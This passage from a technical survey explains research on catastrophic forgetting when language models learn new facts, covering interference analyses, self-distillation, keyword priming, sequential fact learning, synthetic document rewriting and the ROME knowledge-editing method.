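The teacher doesn't know the new facts, so the two parts of the loss conflict on every new answer. With a larger λ the model learned new facts more slowly, and with a smaller one it forgot more. With λ = 1, the model learned nearly as many new facts as in ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the test facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. On 10,000 city-like names, self-distillation kept the drift near 5 per cent, the level for random identifiers.

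The researchers compared this with several methods that restrict the weights directly. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, while a distance penalty pulls the weights towards their values in a saved copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation does the same but pulls harder on weights estimated to matter more for old knowledge. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The table gives each method's best result, as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly at the end.

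| Method | Old facts in the test | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Distance penalty | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

With a stronger setting of elastic weight consolidation, the model kept 86.9 per cent of the old facts but learned only 44.4 per cent of the new ones. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, which normally uses the old training data to estimate how important each weight is. The researchers didn't have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of known facts instead.

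The researchers also tested which tokens the distillation penalty needs to cover. When they applied it at each position to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000, the loss on known facts was about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, the loss was about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit therefore comes from preserving the teacher's relative probabilities for plausible answers, such as a higher probability for Italy than for Greece.

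### Why overlap should cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap by treating the model as an associative memory, a single matrix that stores many pairs. Each subject x has a key k_x, which is its internal representation, and each possible answer y has a vector u_y in the output layer. The memory adds up one product for every stored fact:

W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

where f(x) is the stored answer for subject x. To score answer y for subject x, the memory computes

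s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles to one another, a lookup would return only the subject's own answer. Real keys overlap, so each lookup also returns some of the answers stored for similar subjects.

Suppose training now presents a new subject x_j with the answer a_j. The model converts the scores into probabilities p_y, and the loss is −log p for the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to each score is p_y − 1 for the correct answer and p_y for every other. Since the score of y changes with W in proportion to u_y k_jᵀ, one step at learning rate η changes the memory by

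ΔW_j = η (u_a_j − ū_j) k_jᵀ

Here ū_j = Σ p_y u_y is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The update is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector. It adds the correct answer's vector and subtracts the model's current prediction, ū_j, at a single key.

For an old subject h, the same step changes the score of answer y by

Δs_y(h) = η ⟨u_y, u_a_j − ū_j⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

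The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors component by component and adding the results. The first factor is the answer term, which depends on what the model has to learn and how far its prediction was off. The second is the key overlap, ρ_jh. The equation is the overlap formula from the penguin simulations, with the error measured over possible answers. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece starts with much the same answer term, but its overlap with Milan should be far smaller.

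With M new facts, M such changes add up. Some raise the score of Greece for Milan and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues separate the total into a systematic part, which remains limited as M grows, and a random part. Random pushes accumulate like the steps of a random walk, in which the squares of the step lengths add up. The variance of the random part is therefore at most a constant times η²S_h/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the keys and

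S_h = Σ ρ_jh² = M × (mean squared overlap with h)

The model forgets the old fact when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. If m_h is the lead that the right answer had before fine-tuning, then

P(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function. More new facts, more overlap and a higher learning rate all make forgetting more likely, and a larger initial lead makes it less likely. This fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts, where the right answer presumably had a smaller lead.

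The account also explains why penalties on the weights failed. The size of ΔW_j does not depend on the old subject's key, so a penalty on size restricts all updates, whether or not they threaten old facts. Self-distillation instead restricts changes in the scores of plausible answers, where the interference appears.

### A check with the reported numbers

The rule says that forgetting rises with S, and the reported cosines allow a test of this. For random identifiers the mean cosine with real cities was 0.45. The mean of a set of squares is never less than the square of the mean, so the mean squared overlap is at least 0.45² ≈ 0.20. For a million identifiers,

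S ≥ 1,000,000 × 0.2025 = 202,500

For ten thousand city-like names with a mean cosine of 0.71, S is roughly 10,000 × 0.504 ≈ 5,000. It cannot exceed 10,000, because no cosine exceeds 1. The identifiers therefore have at least 20 times the S of the city-like names and should cause far more forgetting, but in the experiments they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names.

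So the raw cosine cannot be the overlap that matters. For the rule to give the right order, the identifiers' mean squared overlap would have to be less than a hundredth of the city-like names', so a typical overlap would be less than a tenth as large. But the measured ratio is 0.45 to 0.71.

The paper's appendices reduce the conflict but don't resolve it. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings. They give only an upper limit on the variance, so a large S allows a lot of interference but doesn't guarantee it. They also extend the account to memories spread over several layers, each with its own keys, without specifying which layers matter most. The overlap in those layers could differ from the overlap they measured in the last layer. But their argument that S grows slowly for identifiers requires a small overlap, and a cosine of 0.45 isn't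 small.

A probable reason is that internal representations share a large component, whatever the text is about. Ren and colleagues found that similarities between representations are typically positive, which researchers call the narrow cone effect. A shared component would raise every cosine similarity without making an identifier resemble Milan in particular.

The interference from such a component should also largely cancel. The component is the same for every subject, so it adds up the answer terms of all the new facts with equal weight. The sum for Greece is then the number of new places in Greece minus the number the model predicts there. These numbers are nearly equal once the model has learned how common each country is in the training data, and the remaining interference depends on the specific part of each representation. If the shared component contributed 0.43 to every cosine,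 the remaining overlap would be 0.02 for identifiers and 0.28 for city-like names. Ignoring variation between individual names, S would be 400 for a million identifiers and 784 for ten thousand city-like names, which is the right order. But 0.43 was chosen to make the numbers fit, and the paper doesn't report overlaps with the shared component removed.

Two other assumptions don't match the experiment. The derivation keeps the keys fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that they move. It also assumes that the new facts all have different answers, and that none shares the old fact's answer. But there are only roughly 200 countries, so each has about 50 new places when there are ten thousand in total and about 5,000 when there are a million. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that repeated answers increase the constant in the variance limit. That constant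 would be larger for a million identifiers than for ten thousand city-like names, which worsens the conflict with the raw cosines.

### Whether the test rules out learned guessing

When the new subjects look unfamiliar, as in the identifier results, guessing, capacity and everything else that fine-tuning changes together lower the score on known facts by at most 4 points, even after a million new facts. Learned guessing, in the form Kaplan and colleagues tested, is therefore not the main cause of that loss.

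But the model had reliably answered all the held-out questions before. The blind guess that Kang and colleagues described appears on unfamiliar questions. Training on a million identifiers could have made the model much more likely to invent a location for an unknown village, and this test would not have detected it. That would require questions about real but unfamiliar places.

A narrower version of the guessing explanation could account for the difference between the two kinds of name. Suppose the model learns to guess only about subjects that resemble those in the unfamiliar training examples. After training on identifiers, it would guess only about strings beginning "Loc_". After training on city-like names, it could also guess about real cities, especially those it recalls less reliably. This version predicts most of what interference predicts, including the gradual increase over the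 four kinds of name. The main difference is that guessing should produce wrong answers that are common in the training data, whereas interference should produce the answers for the new places whose names most resemble the city's. Kaplan and colleagues report how often the model was wrong about real places, but do not separate these two kinds of error.

### Surprising texts that spread

The associative-memory formula has two factors, and the place-name experiments mostly varied one of them, the overlap. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) kept the theme of the test questions fixed and varied how surprising the new text was.

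The experiments used 1,320 short texts written mostly by Google's Gemini model. Each text led up to one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. One text said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

Each text had a separate training run. While a model trained on ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles, the researchers replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the new text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand. They measured the spread of the keyword, which they call priming, as

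S_prime = average of [P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)]

where the average is over these sentence beginnings and the two probabilities are those before and after training. After learning about joy and vermilion, the model began to use "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. In some cases the keyword displaced answers that the model had previously given with high confidence.

Sun and colleagues tested eight properties of a text that they could measure before training, including its length, readability and overall loss. The best predictor of the spread was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at its place in the text. The lower this probability, the further the keyword spread. Texts with a probability above about one in a thousand caused very little spread. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to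 produce it, even with 20 batches between them.

A ratio can exaggerate an effect, because a very unlikely word may become a hundred times more likely and still be rare. But that doesn't explain the correlation, because all 110 texts for "vermilion" shared the same test sentences and starting probabilities, so differences between them must come from the model's behavior after training. The researchers also had the model write continuations and counted how often the keyword appeared, with similar results.

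The mechanism is less clear. In the associative-memory formula, the answer term is large when the model's prediction is far from the correct answer, so a surprising text should cause larger changes elsewhere. But the push on the correct answer in a single step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a keyword with a probability of one in a hundred and 0.99999 for one in a hundred thousand, so the size of a single step cannot explain why the less likely keyword spreads more.

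The model may instead need to change more in total to learn an unlikely keyword. Sun and colleagues tested this by following the first five steps of training. In PaLM 2, the texts the model memorised fastest also spread most, as this explanation implies, but in Llama and Gemma, speed of memorisation and spread were not linked. The researchers say they still do not understand the mechanism.

Ren and colleagues point to another factor, which is how confident the model was in some other answer. They measure the force of an update by

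E = 1 − 2p + Σ p_y²

where p is the probability of the correct token and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. If the model has no idea and spreads its probability thinly, E is about 1. If it is 95 per cent sure of something else, E is about 1.9. A fact that contradicts a firm belief should thus do more damage than one that is merely new. When the researchers skipped all training tokens with E above 1.5 or 1.8, models kept more of their general abilities, and their scores on the mathematics problems they were learning changed by at most 2.6 points. A threshold of 1.0 blocked much of the new learning as well.

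### Comparison with the penguin

The spread of "vermilion" closely resembles what happened in focused learning about the penguin, when the network began to treat robins as swimmers. In both cases the new answer spread most to similar subjects. The network changed its answers for animals more than for plants, and the keyword "vermilion" spread much less to sentences about jobs or countries than to sentences about colours. Surprise also mattered in both cases, since learning about the trout, which fitted what the network had already learned, did no harm.

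The answers for the million invented places were spread over all countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancelled. By contrast, every presentation of the penguin, or of the sentence about joy, pushes in the same direction, so the total effect grows in proportion to the number of presentations. This may be why as few as three were enough.

Mixing in ordinary text did not prevent the spread, even though it made up seven of the eight examples in each batch. This is consistent with the argument for similarity-weighted interleaving, since general instructions rarely mention the colour of sand and so do little to correct errors about it.

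The parallel is limited because the penguin example involved two conflicting facts, while surprise in Sun and colleagues' study is a property of one word in its context. Scrambled text can be surprising without contradicting anything. Also, their main score measures how far a new word spreads, not how many old facts the model loses.

### Two ways to limit the spread

If surprise causes the spread, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. For each keyword, Sun and colleagues took the four texts that had spread most and had Gemini rewrite them so that related words led up to the keyword. For example, a statement that ripe bananas are vermilion was changed to say that they are a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. The spread fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement.

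Texts chosen for extreme results tend to give milder ones on a second try, but this does not fully explain the smaller spread, because simple rewording reduced it less. A greater concern is that the score counts only the keyword. The rewritten text shifts some of the surprise to "red-orange", so if the model then called sand red-orange, the score would not count it.

Their other method changes the update. After training on a text, they discarded the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes. This cut the spread by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2, about 70 per cent in Gemma and about 50 per cent in Llama. The models retained most of what they had learned from the text, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. When the researchers instead kept only the largest 15 per cent of the changes, both the new fact and its spread survived. The fact is evidently stored redundantly enough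 to survive without the largest changes, while much of the spread depends on them. Sun and colleagues found this method by accident and have no explanation for it.

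## Writing twenty invented facts into a model one at a time

The place-name experiments added thousands of facts together and tested each with the same form of question. In practice, corrections to a model may arrive one after another, and users will ask about them in ways nobody planned for. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into a model in sequence and tested whether it could use each fact straight after learning it, and whether it still could after learning the others.

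### Stating a fact and using it

One of the invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. Most of the others also conflict with ordinary knowledge. Each fact came with five types of question, none of which appeared in the training data.

| Type | Example | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
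| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do at temperatures under −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does cooling affect Zorvathine, compared with an ordinary metal? | It would melt |

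The researchers graded every answer in two ways. Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact without drawing that conclusion, such as replying to the nitrogen question that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The difference between the two scores, which they call the accuracy gap, shows how often a model can state a fact without being able to use it. Before training, the model passed the lenient test on 4 per cent of questions. With the fact in its prompt, it passed on 91 per cent, so the questions were not too hard.

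Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. For each new fact, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next fact. In one condition, the training data repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it consisted of 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios where the fact had consequences, and contrasts with the rule that the fact contradicts.

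Training on a single fact left an accuracy gap of 26 to 28 percentage points with repetition and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. This held for models with four and eight billion weights, and when the researchers trained all the smaller model's weights instead of an adapter.

When O'Neill and colleagues extended the repetition from 24 training steps to 192, the model still did well at recall and paraphrase but showed no consistent improvement on the other three types. Some of the varied examples included worked consequences much like those in the test, which might have given them an unfair advantage, so the researchers also trained a model on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts with no worked consequences. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit came from the varied wording.

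### Why one wording is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar effect in pretraining. In the 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*, they trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, a model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A larger model that went through the data 1,350 times did no better. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Changing only the wording raised it to 41 per cent, and changing only the sentence order raised it to 70 per cent.

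They then trained simple classifiers to read each person's attributes from the model's internal representations. In the model that had seen one biography per person, accuracy for the employer stayed around 2 per cent from the name until the word immediately before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text, as if being born on 2 October and studying at MIT implied a job at Meta. After varied training, the classifier could read all six attributes at the name. On the lookup account of factual recall, repetition had stored the employer under a key that a question mentioning only the name does not match.

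A model can learn from some people's biographies how to store facts about others. When some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people with only one biography. When questions about half the people were included in pretraining rather than saved for fine-tuning, the model reached 86.6 per cent accuracy on the other half, even with only one biography per person. But this kind of transfer has limits, since a pretrained language model has seen a lot of varied text about people, and O'Neill's models still failed to use repeated facts.

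The order of information in a training sentence also matters. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name for 96.7 per cent of descriptions, but it scored only 0.1 per cent when given the name and asked for the description. For facts taught with the name first, it scored 50 per cent when asked for the description and zero when asked for the name. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

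Each of these facts had 30 paraphrases, but all of them kept the original order, so variety helped only with the features that varied. Under the associative-memory formula from the place-name study, a training step stores the second item at the key of the first but nothing at the key of the second, which may explain why order matters. The model can make the inference, since it easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt.

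Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the effect in ordinary pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child in only 33 per cent. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

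Different training can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on one reversed task where Llama scored zero.

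### Rewriting a small collection of documents

A company's internal manual usually words each fact only one way. Several groups have therefore used a language model to rewrite a small collection of documents many times, then trained on the rewrites.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, has a model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how pairs and triples of them are related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. Training Llama 3 8B on them raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. Training on the original texts slightly lowered its accuracy, and training on simple rephrasings brought gains that soon slowed.

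The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a program searches the documents for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Retrieval brought the untrained model to 60.4 per cent, so EntiGraph provided about 80 per cent of that gain without access to the documents. Combining EntiGraph with retrieval brought the score to 62.6 per cent. GPT-4, which wrote the synthetic text, scored 51.3 per cent without the documents, so the trained model can't simply have absorbed what GPT-4 already knew.

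Yang and colleagues explain why rewriting helps even though it adds no new information. A document may connect A with B in one place and B with C in another, without ever connecting A with C. They treat a model as memorising only the connections that it reads, and each rewrite as spelling out some that follow from the source. After t rewrites, the share of all possible connections that the model knows is roughly

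K(t) = p + C (1 − Σ μ_k (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share stated in the source, and C is the further share that a reader could work out by chaining statements together. The rewrites reach some of these connections sooner than others, and μ_k is the proportion reached at rate a_k. The curve rises quickly, then slows, then levels off because rewriting can't add what the source doesn't imply. It closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens.

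In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model generate study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline or inventing an analogy, and then carry them out. The researchers compared this with simpler methods on obscure questions drawn from Wikipedia and on questions about company accounts. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The methods in the three middle rows each used about four billion words of generated text.

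| Training material | Wikipedia questions | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

The generated questions and answers contained slightly more of the tested facts than the Active Reading texts did, so coverage can't explain Active Reading's advantage. The Active Reading texts shared fewer phrases with one another, and Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage to this diversity. They also applied the method to six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. Training on these tokens and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text raised the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent. A general model with 405 billion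 weights scored 17.1 per cent.

Later methods have narrowed the gap to retrieval, though they need similarly large amounts of generated text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined generated documents with generated questions and explained answers. Trained on 700 million tokens based on the same 265 texts as EntiGraph, its best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.4 per cent higher than retrieval in relative terms. Bigger models needed less text. According to the fitted curves, a model with 14 billion weights would match retrieval after training on 102 times as many tokens as the source contained, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as many.

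The instructions for rewriting can be simple. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed prompts for rewrites such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. On 200 short Wikipedia passages, going from 5 rewrites per passage to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2 to 70.7 per cent. They continued to 3,200 rewrites per passage, or 4,000 times as much text as the source. They also found that generators trained by reinforcement learning to write useful examples did well at small scale but became repetitive as the amount of text grew. *KItCAT* (2026) avoids most of the work of rewriting by randomly corrupting some input tokens, so the model never trains on exactly the same text twice.

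### What remains after twenty facts

All these methods teach a whole collection at once. O'Neill and colleagues instead taught a model twenty invented facts one after another. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first nineteen, grading strictly and leaving out the counterfactual questions. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when it had learned every fact from a repeated statement, and 46 per cent when it had learned every fact from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

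Varied examples could have made the early facts harder to erase or made the later training less destructive. To find out which, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, changing each step separately. They did this for 24 different first facts. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model could still answer.

| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
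|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts added 37.6 points on average, while using them for the first fact changed the result by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Variety thus makes a fact easier to use at the time but does not seem to protect it afterwards. How usable a fact remains depends on how the model learns later ones.

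Distillation, which the place-name study had used to limit forgetting, retained less than the 46 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student learned to give the same answers without the fact in its prompt. When the student trained on answers written by the teacher, it retained 13 per cent. When it wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each word, it retained 27 or 31 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured the mismatch between the two. All three versions used the prompts from the varied examples but not the prepared answers.

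O'Neill and colleagues tested whether successive updates interfere less when they use different directions in the weights. They used O-LoRA, which penalises each new adapter for using the same input directions as earlier ones. The penalty reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

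However, the overlap between the adapters was tiny from the start, so the penalty had little to remove. Two random sets of 16 directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions, the width of Qwen3-4B, would overlap by 16/2,560 ≈ 0.006 on average. The penalty also separates the adapters from one another, whereas the overlap formula concerns how strongly a new update responds to the representation of an old subject. The result shows that separating the adapters isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out the interference account.

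Even with the better training method, which used varied examples, teaching the model twenty facts lowered its average score on 100 general test items, mostly mathematics and school subjects, from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. None of these models had integrated the new facts by the definition used so far, which requires older knowledge to stay intact.

### Erased or out of reach

A model that no longer answers questions about Zorvathine may still have some record of it. O'Neill and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to a standard statement of each fact. Among facts taught by repetition, they found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact after being taught the twentieth, yet a median of 69 per cent of the original rise in log probability remained. Of the model's wrong answers, 68.8 per cent contained material from a fact it had learned later.

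This is indirect evidence of survival. Training on other invented statements may make any statement of the same type more likely, in which case part of the trace would not be specific to that fact. The researchers also did not try to recover the lost answers.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did try to recover a model's lost accuracy. They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. They then retrained copies of the model for one pass on half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 per cent for the copy taken after 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for one taken at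 the end of training. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts throughout.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its alignment to the task, meaning its ability to use stored knowledge to answer a certain kind of question. The early steps mainly undid changes in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22 per cent.

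*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports forgetting that partly reversed without retraining on old material. The model first learned about two groups of people, A and B, with each group's attributes drawn from a separate list. It was then trained only on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined.

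They reproduced this in an associative memory where every subject's key has a shared part and an individual part:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for all subjects, e_i belongs to subject i alone, and α sets the size of the shared part. During training on new facts, the representation h_a of an old subject moves approximately as

dh_a/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Every old subject therefore moves in the same direction. If the new answers all come from one list, this common shift favours that list, and answers from the other list lose out. The differences between the old subjects remain, so the facts are hidden rather than erased.

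Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large shift common to all of them shrinks the part specific to each. At first this helps with the new facts, because it weakens the model's wrong guesses about each new subject. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift weakens those too, and training reduces it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline that does not reverse.

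If the new answers come from both lists, the common pushes cancel out and only the slow decline remains. This supports the earlier suggestion that a shared component of the keys did little harm in the place-name study, where the answers covered all countries. It also implies that the damage from names like Bergadena was mostly lasting.

Palit and colleagues tested the idea on the one-billion-weight OLMo 2. Recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned attributes, but it never recovered when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. The researchers' explanation is that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not undo it. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update brought back most of the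 lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one model.

Even without fine-tuning, a model can fail to produce facts it encodes. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares what models encode internally with what they output, and describes cases where a model ranks the right answer above all the wrong ones but almost never generates it, even over many attempts. Such a fact is little more useful to the model's users than one it has lost.

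### Variety without replay

In complementary learning systems theory, replaying old examples protects old knowledge. O'Neill's sequences never repeated an earlier fact, yet the model kept almost half of the earlier facts when the later ones were reworded, and lost nearly all of them when they weren't. The 1995 simulations don't directly explain this, since they presented each fact in only one form.

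One possibility is that varied training changes the model less. O'Neill and colleagues report that 24 steps on one sentence produce a larger net change in the weights than 24 steps on different examples. As with the penguin, repeated updates in the same direction add up and do more harm to old facts. The researchers did not match the sizes of the updates, so they can't say how much of the benefit comes from the smaller change.

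The direction of the change may matter as well. A model trained on a single statement can reduce its loss by making that statement's words likely after almost any prompt. This would be the kind of common shift that Palit and colleagues describe, and nothing in the training data would penalize it. With 24 prompts that need different answers, the shortcut works less well, and the model has to connect the answers to Zorvathine. Later facts do intrude into wrong answers, which fits this explanation, but nobody has looked for the shift in O'Neill's models.

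Some of the varied examples also contain a little replay. For example, text that contrasts Zorvathine with ordinary metals repeats how ordinary metals behave. This could protect general knowledge, but it cannot explain why the model remembered other invented facts, which the examples never mentioned.

In the theory, learning is slow so that it can extract what many experiences have in common. The theory can accommodate the result if this reason also applies within a single fact. Different wordings of a fact have the fact in common, whereas repetitions of one sentence also share its exact words and order. Varied wording would then keep only the changes that suit all the contexts of one fact, just as interleaving keeps only those that suit a whole set of facts. This is an extension of the theory, and it still leaves old knowledge without active protection.

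That fits the remaining losses in O'Neill's experiment and the practice of the groups that rewrite documents. EntiGraph, Active Reading and Synthetic Mixed Training all mix ordinary pretraining text into their varied material. Lin and colleagues found that adding such text helped even with the new facts. As they added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model got worse at questions about the original documents. When asked who won a certain award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. They then raised the learning rate and added much more general text, keeping the number of steps on the original documents at 5,000. The largest of these runs took 200,000 steps in total. Accuracy recovered both on the original documents and on a separate test of older knowledge. The researchers don't know why general text helped with the new facts.

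## Editing single facts directly in the weights

When a model trains on documents, gradient descent determines which weights change. Knowledge editing instead calculates a change to a few chosen weights, meant to replace one fact and leave the others intact. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". An edit replaces the object with a new one.

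Many current editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To decide where to edit, they gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the input vectors of the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, so ROME edits one of those layers.

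### The smallest change that stores a fact

ROME treats the second weight matrix of the feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that returns the value Wk for a key k. The key for the edited subject, k\*, is the layer's internal activity at the end of the subject's name, averaged over various short random texts placed before the name. To find the new value, v\*, ROME uses gradient descent, without changing any weights, to search for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "Michael Jordan is a".

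Many matrices return v\* for k\*. ROME picks the one that disturbs the stored keys least:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Here K holds the stored keys as columns and V holds their values. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the stored keys. It records how heavily the keys use each direction. Nobody can list the keys that pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

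Multiplying the change by any other key k shows what happens to that key's output:

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction at the end is the share of the edit that leaks onto k. If C is the identity matrix, this share depends only on the ordinary overlap between the two keys, as in the account of fine-tuning on invented place names.

A memory with two dimensions is enough to show what C does. Let k\* = (0.7, 0.714), which has a length of almost exactly 1, and let k = (1, 0). With C as the identity, 70 per cent of the change leaks onto k. Now suppose the memory already holds 100 keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), so that C = diag(100, 1). The inverse divides the first component by 100, and the share becomes

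(0.7 / 100) / (0.49 / 100 + 0.51) = 0.007 / 0.515 ≈ 0.014

Only about 1.4 per cent leaks onto the common key, but the leak onto the rare key, (0, 1), grows from 71 to 139 per cent, so the rare key's output moves further than that of the subject being edited. Overall, the squared disturbance summed over all 101 keys falls from 49.5 to 1.9 times the squared length of v\* − Wk\*, but the edit does more damage to whatever the model stores in seldom-used directions. C measures how much the sampled text uses a direction, which is a poor guide to how much people would mind losing what is stored there.

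### One edit at a time

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. They repeated this check with reworded prompts. They also checked that the model still assigns a higher probability to the original answer for neighbours, meaning similar subjects for which that answer is right.

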